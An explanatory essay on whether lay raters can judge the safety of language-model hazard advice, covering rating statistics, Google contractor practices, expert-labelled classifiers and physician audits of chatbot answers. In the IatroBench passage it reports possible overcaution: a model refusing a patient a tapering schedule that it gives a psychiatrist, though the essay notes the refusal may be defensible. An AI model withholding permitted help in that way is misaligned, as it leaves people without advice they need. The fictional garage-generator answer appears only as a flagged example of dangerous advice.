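# Whether lay raters can judge the safety of hazard advice from language models

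## What does a rater of hazard advice have to judge, and who does the rating now?

Hazard advice is guidance on avoiding or responding to a physical danger, such as a toxic substance, fire, electricity, gas, unsafe food or a medicine. People have long got it from labels, helplines and neighbours, and now also get it from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The companies that build these models pay people to judge the answers. Some are domain experts, such as toxicologists, electricians or physicians, who have trained and work in the field concerned. Many are lay raters, who have no such training. Lay raters' verdicts influence what later users read, so it matters whether they can tell sound advice from advice that only seems sound. Most experiments that test this directly used medical advice, so how far each result applies to other hazards, such as a gas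 leak or drain cleaner, has to be considered separately.

### A generator in a power cut

Suppose a storm has cut the power and someone asks a chatbot where to run a portable generator. One possible answer:

> Run it outdoors, at least 20 feet from the house, with the exhaust pointing away from windows, doors and vents. Do not use the garage, even with the door open. The exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which you cannot see or smell. Keep a working carbon monoxide alarm in the house.

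And another:

> Never run it inside your living space. The exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which you cannot see or smell and which can kill. If you have a garage, set it up there with the main door fully open so the fumes can escape, and keep the door into the house shut. Keep a working carbon monoxide alarm in the house.

The garage advice in this sample answer is dangerous. Carbon monoxide from an engine such as a portable generator can build up to deadly levels in a garage and leak into the house, even with the main door open. A generator should run only outdoors, at least 20 feet from doors, windows and vents.

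The outdoor answer is right, and the garage answer could kill a family. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2026) tells people to run generators outdoors only, at least 20 feet from buildings, with the exhaust directed away from openings, and it rules out garages "even if doors or windows are open". CPSC's *Winter Storm May Knock Out Power* explains that open doors and windows do not let in enough air to stop carbon monoxide building up to lethal levels. The same notice rules out porches and carports, and puts US deaths from generator fumes at nearly 100 a year. Victims may pass out before they notice feeling sick or dizzy. CPSC's *Generators and Engine-Driven Tools* compares the carbon monoxide from one generator to that from hundreds of cars.

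Most of the garage answer is true. It names the right gas, says it has no smell and recommends an alarm. The fatal part is the advice to rely on an open door, which agrees with everyday experience because opening a door does clear the smell of paint or burnt toast. The tone and grammar give no sign of the mistake, so to catch it a rater has to know either the official rule or roughly how much gas a small engine produces compared with how much escapes through a doorway.

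A rater's verdict can be marked right or wrong only by comparing it with a reference judgement, usually expert consensus or official guidance. Even for generators, official guidance varies slightly. The State of Maine and the CPSC both say not to run one in a garage, but Maine asks for it to be at least 15 feet away and the CPSC asks for 20, so an answer that gives 15 feet meets Maine's guidance but not the CPSC's.

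Raters also have to judge more than accuracy. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, a project page about security and privacy advice, says an answer should come from the right sources, fit the user's situation and lead to safe, feasible steps. These criteria seem to apply readily to physical hazards. Advice to run a generator outdoors, 20 feet from the building, is accurate, but someone in a fourth-floor apartment may have nowhere to put one and so still have no plan.

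### What developers do with the verdicts

Developers can use a rating to train a model, test it, or train a filter placed in front of it, and a wrong rating does different damage in each case.

The training use starts from preference ratings: a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Privacy International's *Hidden humans make artificial intelligence* gives the technique its usual name, reinforcement learning with human feedback. The developer first fits a second model, called a reward model, which assigns every answer a score $r$. The usual assumption is that the gap between two scores fixes how often raters choose one answer over the other:

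$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer the garage answer, perhaps because it keeps the user out of the rain. The reward model will learn to score it about 0.85 higher than the outdoor answer, since $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. This difference depends only on the raters' choices, not on the carbon monoxide risk, so if raters miss the error, training will push the model towards it.

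When ratings are used as a test, raters score a sample of answers from each version of the model, and the developer compares the scores. An inaccurate rating doesn't change the model, but it misleads whoever decides which version to release. The last use of ratings is to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Raters label answers as safe or harmful, and the classifier learns to reproduce those labels and screens live conversations. The classifier will tend to miss whatever the raters systematically missed.

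Most safety labelling, however, requires a different judgement from the generator example. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) describes the dominant approach as giving a model harmful or adversarial prompts and checking that its responses are benign. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) similarly criticises safety evaluations for concentrating on dangerous capabilities such as hacking and bad tendencies such as scheming, while millions of people are asking for personal advice. The question about the generator is innocent, and both answers are polite, lawful and visibly concerned for the user's welfare. A rater following instructions to look for offensive or illicit content would pass them both.

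For example, in the dataset that Movva and colleagues analysed, 112 crowd workers each rated all 350 conversations on sensitive topics with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. They answered yes or no on five criteria: harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and increased polarisation. A conversation counted as unsafe if it got a yes on any of them. Only the misinformation criterion required the workers to judge directly whether a statement was true.

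GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rated 27 of these conversations safe when more than half the workers had rated them unsafe. In 17 of the 27, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or interpersonal advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous reply. So the workers were often reacting to a chatbot giving advice at all, regardless of its content. They may have been following instructions, but we can't tell because the full rating guidelines are unpublished. Either way, a rater with this habit would flag both the garage answer and the outdoor answer.

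### How to measure a rater

The number of errors a rater catches is a poor measure of judgment by itself, because anyone can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging every answer. The false alarm rate is needed too. If a rater flags 80 of 100 unsafe answers and 20 of 100 sound ones, the detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 20%.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a single number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which expresses how well a rater separates bad answers from good ones regardless of general strictness:

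$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so $z(0.5) = 0$. $z(0.8)$ is about 0.84 and $z(0.2)$ is about −0.84, which gives the rater above a d′ of 1.68. A rater who flags 70% of the unsafe answers and 70% of the sound ones has a d′ of zero, which is no better than chance.

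Two raters can behave very differently and still have the same d′. A nervous rater who flags 95% of the unsafe answers and 50% of the sound ones scores 1.64. So does a relaxed one who flags 50% and 5%. They are equally good at seeing the difference and have drawn the line in different places. A developer can move the line with an instruction ("when in doubt, flag it"), but no instruction of that sort supplies knowledge the rater lacks. (The formula does assume that a rater's sense of danger follows bell curves of the same width for good and bad answers, which is a convenience more than a fact.)

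Reliability is how far raters agree with one another. Raw agreement overstates it, because raters agree on some answers by chance. If two raters each pass 90 answers in 100, they will agree on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance. These two raters would get a kappa of 0 for agreeing on 82 answers, 0.5 for 91, and 1 for all 100.

Validity is how closely ratings match the truth, and agreement among raters doesn't guarantee it. If all ten raters pass the garage answer, they agree perfectly and are all wrong. Published results often report agreement where a reader might expect validity. Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the crowd workers' average rating, higher than about four in five of the individual workers had. This measures how well GPT-4 reproduces the crowd's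 opinion, and the result would be the same if the crowd were mistaken.

### Google's contractors

Google's rating arrangements are unusually well documented, mostly because its contractors have talked to reporters. Complaints about raters' expertise go back at least to 2023, when Bloomberg, as quoted by OSNews, reported that contractors without specific expertise were assessing answers on medication doses, sometimes with three minutes per answer.

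Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) summarises a TechCrunch investigation into GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing company that supplies raters for Gemini. Until December 2024, raters were instructed to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise, in coding or mathematics for example. That month, a new instruction required them not to skip prompts that need specialised knowledge, to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", and to add a note saying that they lacked the background. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific training could previously have declined.

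Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. The first point has some merit, since a lay rater can say whether an answer about heart drugs is readable. But under the new instruction, a lay rater would judge the garage answer on the parts they understand, which are the clear layout, the warning about an invisible gas and the advice to fit an alarm. All of these deserve good marks. The rater does not understand the lethal part of the answer, and may not realise that there is anything there to understand. The note about missing expertise helps only when raters know what they are missing, as they do with cardiology but may not with a generator in a garage, which looks like a matter of common sense.

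Google's second point is harder to assess. If contractors' ratings only measure the product, their errors mislead Google about Gemini but don't change Gemini until someone acts on the ratings. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes work that sounds closer to training. One GlobalLogic rater often graded and rewrote AI responses, or drafted detailed instructions that Google used to train its products. The two accounts are compatible if different teams do different jobs, and the word "directly" in Google's statement allows for considerable indirect influence on the model.

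Reports from 2025 suggest that the practice continued. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a Guardian investigation in which raters with no special expertise had to verify answers on architecture, astrophysics and medical guidance. One rater, under pressure to work faster, was handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and said she pictured a newly diagnosed person reading what she had edited. Google again answered that the ratings do not directly affect its models. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* reports similar complaints about medical answers, but it also draws on the Guardian and so adds little independent evidence. All of this evidence is testimony from workers, some of them in dispute with their employer, backed in the 2024 case by the written guidelines. It establishes that lay people rated medical answers, but not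 how often they misjudged them.

Fraizer put the number of GlobalLogic raters on the Google contract at about 1,400 in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. A union organiser estimated that Google might use as many as 12,000 AI workers across all its contractors. Pay for "generalist" raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work.

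A higher degree does not make a rater an expert on hazards. The super rater at the centre of Fraizer's article had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, and a recruiter looking for teachers had found him. Someone with that background may well write better and reason more carefully than most people, but nothing in it covers carbon monoxide. Many super raters were among the more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products who lost their jobs later in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, while Google was reportedly developing an AI model to rate AI responses.

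### What Google asks of its search raters

Google also employs raters for its search engine and publishes their instructions. The *General Guidelines* (2025, 11 September edition) list what a rater of web pages needs: experience using the web "as an ordinary user", in-depth knowledge of the guidelines, and practice. Raters who do not know the language or the locality well enough should tell their employer.

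The guidelines set a very high standard for pages on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where content could significantly affect someone's health, finances or safety. A topic can qualify in two ways, and the division roughly matches the one between illicit and incorrect content. Some topics, such as self-harm or violent extremism, are harmful in themselves. Others become harmful if the content is inaccurate. Examples include the symptoms of a heart attack, what to do in an earthquake, tsunami evacuation routes and when to go to the emergency room. In doubtful cases, raters ask whether a careful person would seek out experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, and whether even minor inaccuracies could do damage.

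An ordinary person can answer those questions. Recognising that generator safety is a subject for experts is much easier than being an expert in it. The search rater then relies heavily on who made the page and what independent sources say about them. Google explains elsewhere that a health site with content from doctors, produced by a medical institution, would count as having high expertise and trustworthiness. This is a sensible way to use lay people, because they can tell whether a site belongs to a hospital even though they cannot tell whether a dose is right.

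Judging advice by its source works much less well for a chatbot. The garage answer and the outdoor answer come from the same model, with the same reputation and no medical institution behind either, so the rater is left with only the claim to judge. The September 2025 edition of Google's rater guidelines added examples for AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's results, but Google told Search Engine Land that this was a minor update (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*).

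The guidelines also bear on Google's statement about its contractors because, at least for search, measuring a system and improving it are not fully separate. They say that no single rating can move a page up or down in the results. They also say that ratings measure how well search engines work and help improve them by supplying examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

### Licensed experts

Some developers and public bodies pay for expertise. OpenAI had physicians write the rubrics (lists of points an answer must contain or avoid) for its medical test HealthBench. Outlier, a company that supplies people to train AI, asks medical professionals to apply their clinical knowledge to health tools. The most fully described case is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that needed a filter for an experiment on people.

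In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had received advice reported following it. For high-stakes advice, the share was still above 60%. This is a fair reason to care who checks the advice these systems give.

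To protect the participants, the institute worked with Pareto AI, a commercial partner, to recruit licensed professionals. Nine expert advisers, including doctors, therapists and coaches, helped to write rubrics for a scale from 0 (insignificant harm) to 4 (severe harm). GPT-4 then generated user questions and replies meant to fall at each level. Two professionals independently graded each of the 6,707 examples, and a third stepped in when their grades differed by more than one point. Pareto's *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety* is a vendor's account and hardly neutral, but it describes well how this work differed from ordinary safety labelling. These graders judged whether a competent practitioner would consider the advice appropriate for the situation, whereas a moderator checks whether a text breaks a rule.

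The institute used the grades to train a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to classify advice as safe or harmful. On held-out examples, half of them harmful, the trained model was 96% accurate, compared with 77% for the same model without this training and 93% for GPT-4o, which had no special training. If each system made errors equally often on safe and harmful examples, these accuracies correspond to a d′ of about 3.5 for the trained classifier, 1.5 for the untrained one and 3.0 for GPT-4o.

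These figures are inflated because they exclude hard cases. The safe-or-harmful test left out level 2, the middle of the scale, and Luettgau and colleagues had already dropped 423 examples on which the graders disagreed too much. The trained classifier was right 70% of the time when it had to choose among all five levels. Agreement among the professionals was low, with a kappa of 0.35 on medical advice and 0.11 on mental health, so their labels are uncertain too. Because the classifier's accuracy only measures how well it matches those labels, it can be no more valid than they are.

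During the experiment, the classifier checked every message, and the system replaced any that it flagged. A later manual review of the flagged messages found that 0.09% of all messages contained potentially harmful advice, which would have reached 22 participants without the replacements. The true figure may be higher, since nobody reviewed the messages that the classifier didn't flag. At a rate of 0.09%, a human rater would have to read about 1,100 messages to find one harmful one, and even with a false alarm rate of only 4% would wrongly flag about 44 sound messages in the process.

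It is doubtful how much of this carries over to other hazards. The training examples cover medicine, mental health, careers and relationships. The 17 medical topics range from surgery to obstetrics but do not include poisoning. Gas, fire, electricity and household chemicals are not topics either, so the set has no topic under which a licensed professional would have graded the garage answer.

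## How does hazard advice from language models go wrong?

The garage answer fails because it includes the false claim that an open door lets out enough of the exhaust. Advice can also fail when every sentence in it is true. The faulty answers in this table are fictional.

| Fault | Faulty answer | Sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Freezing raw chicken kills the bacteria on it. | Freezing stops bacteria growing but does not reliably kill them. Cooking does. |
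| Missing warning | Steps for cleaning a bathroom with bleach, with nothing about other cleaners. | Never mix bleach with other cleaning products, because some mixtures give off toxic gas. |
| Wrong quantity or distance | Keep a portable heater one foot from the curtains. | Keep it at least three feet away. |
| Wrong order of steps | Pull a person who is getting an electric shock clear, then switch off the power. | Switch off the power first, because the current can pass into the rescuer. |
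| Wrong urgency | If a child has swallowed a button battery, see the family doctor this week. | Go to an emergency department at once. |
| Right in general, wrong for this person | A deaf user asks about smoke alarms and learns to fit a standard one on every floor. | Fit alarms with a flashing light and a vibrating pad. |
| Needless alarm | Leave the house, because the smoke alarm chirps once a minute. | A regular single chirp usually means a low battery. Replace it. |

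A rater who knows the subject can find a false statement or a wrong distance by reading the answer. Noticing a missing warning requires knowing beforehand that it should be there. Noticing that advice is wrong for the person who asked requires reading the question as closely as the answer. Needless warnings can also be dangerous, because someone who has twice left the house over a detector's low battery may remove the battery for good.

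Some faults in real answers fit more than one row. In an audit described below, a parent asked what to do if a child swallows a penny. GPT-4o advised staying calm, calling the paediatrician and watching for symptoms. The physician who marked this answer objected that the chatbot had not checked whether the object was a penny, since a button battery looks similar and needs emergency removal. This fault could count as a missing warning, wrong urgency or a poor fit to the child.

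### The man who replaced his salt

A poisoning case from the United States shows that the fault in a model's advice can be hard to identify even after the harm is clear. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him on psychiatric grounds.

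His blood test showed too much chloride, but bromide falsely raises the chloride reading on the usual test. A bromide test found 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide salts, but doctors now seldom see it. The man recovered over three weeks in hospital.

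As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove the chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. According to the case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, the swap he read about was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". For three months he ate sodium bromide he had bought online.

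Nobody treating the man had his chat log, so the model's words are unknown. Eichenberger and colleagues inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters. It contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible.

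How the answer went wrong depends on what the man asked. If he asked about chloride in general, the answer may have been true, and its fault was that it lacked a warning. If he said he wanted something to eat, the same answer was dangerously false. It's also unclear whether a warning would have stopped him, because he had studied nutrition at college and considered the diet a personal experiment.

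According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was working to reduce such risks and to train its products to point users towards professional advice. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, along with the five health questions that people most often ask AI (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). None repeated the bromide mistake. Illingworth judged the answers good but complained of "invisible" omissions.

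This is encouraging, but the test was small, and it used a guess at the man's wording because the chat log was unavailable. Developers had also had more than a year to notice this famous failure, so a good answer about bromide is weak evidence of how models handle chemicals that have never made the news.

### How often physicians find the advice unsafe

A single case can't show how common bad advice is, so physicians have marked large batches of answers. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They used 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. In late 2024 they put each question to four chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (Llama 3.0 for 15 of the questions). Newer models have since replaced all four. Fifteen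 physicians marked the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

An answer counted as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician in that specialty would write. It also counted as unsafe if any part could harm a patient who acted on it.

| Chatbot | Problematic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

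Gemini gave problematic answers 27.5% of the time, a rate between Claude's and GPT-4o's. One of the worst faults was advice to give water to infants, which more than one chatbot gave in reply to more than one question. Water can kill a young baby, although extra fluids are sensible for a constipated adult. Gemini also recommended breastfeeding straight after pumping to maintain the milk supply, which is the wrong order. A mother who wants more milk should feed first and pump afterwards, so that the baby gets a full meal.

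All four chatbots gave problematic answers to nine of the questions. One was how to treat hypothermia, which is about the closest the audit comes to a physical hazard outside ordinary illness.

Only one physician read each answer in the audit, so it is unknown how often a second physician would have agreed. The harm is hypothetical because no patient acted on the advice. Each question was a single line with no details about the patient, and the most common problem was that the chatbot did not ask for any. The physicians had labels for unsafe advice, false or outdated content, missing information, missing questions and poor writing, but none for needless alarm, so the audit did not measure how often it occurred.

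For a second audit, published in BMJ Open, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five topics in February 2025: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*). Two experts in each field rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% were "highly problematic". Houston (2026) reported the 20% figure in the Irish Times, in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*

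The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they concede that this may have inflated the rates. Open-ended questions accounted for 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. "Problematic" was also a broader category than "unsafe" was for Draelos and colleagues, because it included advice that might only lead someone to an ineffective treatment. The 20% is therefore not evidence that chatbots had become worse since late 2024, and the versions tested were already more than a year old when the results came out in April 2026.

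Audits from the second half of 2026 mostly found rates of unsafe answers close to those reported by Draelos and colleagues. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* found that 10 of 100 answers about hand, foot and mouth disease were unsafe. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* found that 28 of 300 answers about nerve pain from diabetes were unsafe, and classed six of the 28 as major. In both audits ChatGPT had the lowest rate, 5%, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao the highest, 15%. Those differences could easily be chance, since each chatbot in the first audit answered 20 questions, so 5% is one answer and 15% is three. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* found that 16 of 150 answers about mouth ulcers were potentially unsafe.

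Two other audits fall well outside this range. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reported on 44 answers about a wrist injury from ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity. None met the audit's definition of potentially harmful advice, though eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Gemini and four from Copilot. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* examined 40 answers each from ChatGPT and Gemini, and found a safety concern in 15% of ChatGPT's and 62.5% of Gemini's. The concerns included failing to send someone for an examination and steering people too firmly towards clear aligners.

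The rate of "unsafe" advice depends so heavily on the subject and the definition that no single percentage describes chatbots in general. These rates also can't be used to estimate how often advice on gas or electricity is unsafe, since a missed dental referral is very different from carbon monoxide exposure.

### Household products and laboratories

There seems to be no audit of comparable size for advice on gas, fire, electricity, spoiled food or household chemicals. The BMJ Open audit covered nutrition, one of the subjects on which the chatbots did worst, but knowing which diet is healthy is a different matter from food safety, such as whether week-old rice is safe to eat.

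In late 2024, the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports ran a small comparison of several chatbots with its own experts. NBC Washington's *Asking AI chatbots health questions?* describes three of the answers. Gemini was nearly right about where to put carbon monoxide alarms, but it suggested putting one inside an attached garage, where the temperature can damage the battery or sensor. The alarm should be near the garage but not inside it.

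Microsoft's Copilot was asked how to filter PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, out of tap water. Its answer could lead a buyer to trust any activated carbon or reverse osmosis filter, but only some of them are meant for PFAS. Consumer Reports advises checking that a filter has NSF/ANSI 53 certification and that its maker specifically claims it removes PFAS. Meta AI was asked whether children can play with water beads, small toys that can block the bowel or the airway if a child swallows them. Consumer Reports' answer is "absolutely not", but Meta AI mentioned parental supervision and little else about the danger.

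Three answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the faults physicians find in medical advice also occur with household hazards. The alarm example is particularly hard for a rater to judge because an extra alarm in the garage sounds like extra caution.

Laboratory safety tests come closer to covering chemicals and electricity, although their users are scientists and technicians. *LabOPBench* (October 2026) includes 21 questions on experiment safety and gives each model two scores. GPT-5.5 got 42.9% and 50.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 got 33.3% and 40.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29.4% and 27.0%. With so few questions, each one is worth almost five percentage points. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the other answers were dangerous, since an answer can lose marks for being incomplete. Still, Opus 4.7 did better at planning experiments, with 54.7% on both scores, than at making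 them safe.

Older safety tests often used multiple-choice questions, which may make models look safer than they are. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models that can interpret images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on laboratory tasks for robots, using standards based on US workplace safety regulations. High scores on general multiple-choice safety questions did not reliably predict safe behaviour in these tasks. Performance depended largely on whether a model identified the unsafe features of a scene and inferred the hidden hazards.

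A multiple-choice question removes much of that difficulty by presenting the hazard to the model. Someone asking how to clear a blocked drain may not mention the product they poured in an hour ago, so the model has to raise that possibility to answer safely. The comparison with household advice is only suggestive, because LABSHIELD tested robots' plans rather than conversations with householders.

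### Have omissions replaced false statements?

Illingworth's retest suggests that chatbots now fail more by leaving things out than by getting things wrong. The largest body of evidence for this comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose updated results include tests from spring 2026. The study is based on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Physicians scored 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action scored 7 or higher was an error of omission, and recommending one scored 3 or lower was an error of commission.

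Across 20 recent language models and four medical tools that search reference works before answering, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. (Doing nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models did.)

The grading contributed to this result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor who had asked. Someone who smells gas needs to take far fewer actions, so there is less to leave out, but a single omission could be fatal.

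Omissions can also become a larger share of faults without becoming more common. If an old model makes 20 false statements and 20 omissions per 100 answers, and a new one makes 5 false statements and 20 omissions, omissions rise from 50% of faults to 80%. In the 2024 audit, Draelos and colleagues found important information missing from 18% to 22% of each chatbot's answers, while false or otherwise problematic content was more than three times as common from Llama as from Claude. Better models seem to have made fewer false statements without leaving out much less. But the audit compared four models from the same few months, so it doesn't show how models changed over time.

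Caution may cause some of the omissions. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, wrote 60 medical scenarios and gave many of them to models in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left and cannot find a doctor to prescribe more. Alprazolam is a tranquilliser, and stopping it suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five of its answers, but provided one in all five when a psychiatrist asked.

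A physician could defend the refusal, though. The patient also got a warning about stopping suddenly and a list of places to seek a short-term prescription, and according to the benchmark's own reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full taper.

Opus 4.6 averaged 0.16 for harmful statements, on a scale from 0 to 3, and 0.79 for harmful omissions, on a scale from 0 to 4. Gringras chose situations in which the right answer would conflict with a model's safety training, which favoured omissions over harmful statements. The number of omissions found also depended heavily on the evaluator and its instructions. A detailed evaluation, run by Opus 4.6 itself, found 551 answers with at least one harmful omission. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using a simpler rubric, found none in 477 of those.

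Omissions aren't new, since Yau et al. (2024) had already found that chatbots' information on when to seek urgent care was often incomplete as well as inaccurate. Models also still make false statements, as they did in the eight inaccurate answers about wrist injuries. There is fairly good evidence that omissions now outnumber false statements in strong models' medical advice, but poor evidence that omissions have become more frequent.

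A better test would put the same questions to each new generation of models and have the same experts count both kinds of fault. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* tested three generations on the same 376 prompts. Reviewers found 25.8% of answers inappropriate for GPT-3.5, 16% for GPT-4 and 20.4% for GPT-4o, the newest of the three. Where GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, 21.5% of the later models' answers were inappropriate. The reviewers sorted faults into safety, privacy, accuracy and bias, with no separate category for omissions.

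For household hazards there is only the Consumer Reports comparison, in which two of the three answers already failed by omission in 2024.

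## Can lay people tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice?

In the experiment closest to a lay rater's job, members of the public accepted 95% of a language model's more accurate answers to health questions and 87% of its less accurate ones (*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025). An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the method and the full figures.

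### GPT-3's answers to patients

The researchers collected 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where physicians answer health questions, along with a physician's reply to each. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians each scored every GPT-3 answer, giving three points if all of it was accurate, two for "maybe" and one if any of it was inaccurate. Answers with at least ten of the twelve points counted as high-accuracy (56%) and the rest as low-accuracy (44%).

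About 100 people from an online panel took part in each of three experiments. Each person read ten questions with one answer apiece, drawn at random from 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 physicians' replies. In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written the answers. They said whether each answer was valid and rated other aspects of it from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) |
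|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Physician | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

If "not valid" counts as a flag, these lay people had a detection rate of 13% on the low-accuracy answers and a false alarm rate of 5% on the high-accuracy ones. Converting both rates into positions on the bell curve gives:

$$z(0.13) \approx -1.13, \qquad z(0.05) \approx -1.64$$

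$$d' = -1.13 - (-1.64) \approx 0.5$$

A d′ of 0.5 is poor. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone with this d′ who saw one accurate and one inaccurate answer side by side would pick the accurate one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. These participants were also very lenient. A developer could tell them to be stricter, but to catch 80% of the low-accuracy answers, they would also have to flag about 63% of the high-accuracy ones.

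Even this small ability is uncertain, because the difference between 95% and 87% was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A gap this large could fairly easily occur by chance among people who could not tell the answers apart at all. The third experiment, which repeated the questions with 100 new people, makes chance a less likely explanation. The answers were randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help. Averaged over the three labels, participants accepted about 95% of high-accuracy answers and 88% of low-accuracy ones, which again gives a d′ of about 0.5.

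But both groups saw the same 60 GPT-3 answers, and the high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers were to different questions. Hard questions may have produced vaguer answers, and participants may have rated those lower for being vague, without noticing any error. However, participants were also told to imagine asking their own doctor the question, which gave them little reason to look for errors. A paid rater looking for faults might find more of them.

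Lay people rejected 19% of physicians' replies and 13% of low-accuracy GPT-3 answers, a difference that was not significant either. Nobody had sorted the physicians' replies by accuracy, but if they were all accurate, these rates would give a d′ of about −0.25, slightly worse than guessing.

The first experiment asked participants whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and felt just as confident when they were wrong. Identifying who wrote an answer is a different skill from judging its accuracy. A rater who can't tell whether an answer came from a doctor or an AI might still notice a wrong dose in it.

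### Were the low-accuracy answers wrong?

Answers in the "low accuracy" group were not necessarily dangerous. The four physicians judged how accurate, complete and definite each answer was, but not whether following it could harm a patient. Their instructions defined "maybe" as information that is up for debate or depends heavily on the situation. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scored nine points, so it could fall into the low-accuracy group even if no physician found an error in it. Accepting such an answer is a much smaller mistake than accepting advice to run a generator in a garage. The physicians' marks are therefore not enough to support Shekar and colleagues' statement that participants were ready to follow "potentially harmful medical advice".

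In one published example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The HealthTap physician said it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a tube that drains the escaped air so the lung can expand again. GPT-3's answer is grammatical and suitably cautious, so a reader who has never heard of subcutaneous emphysema has no reason to doubt it.

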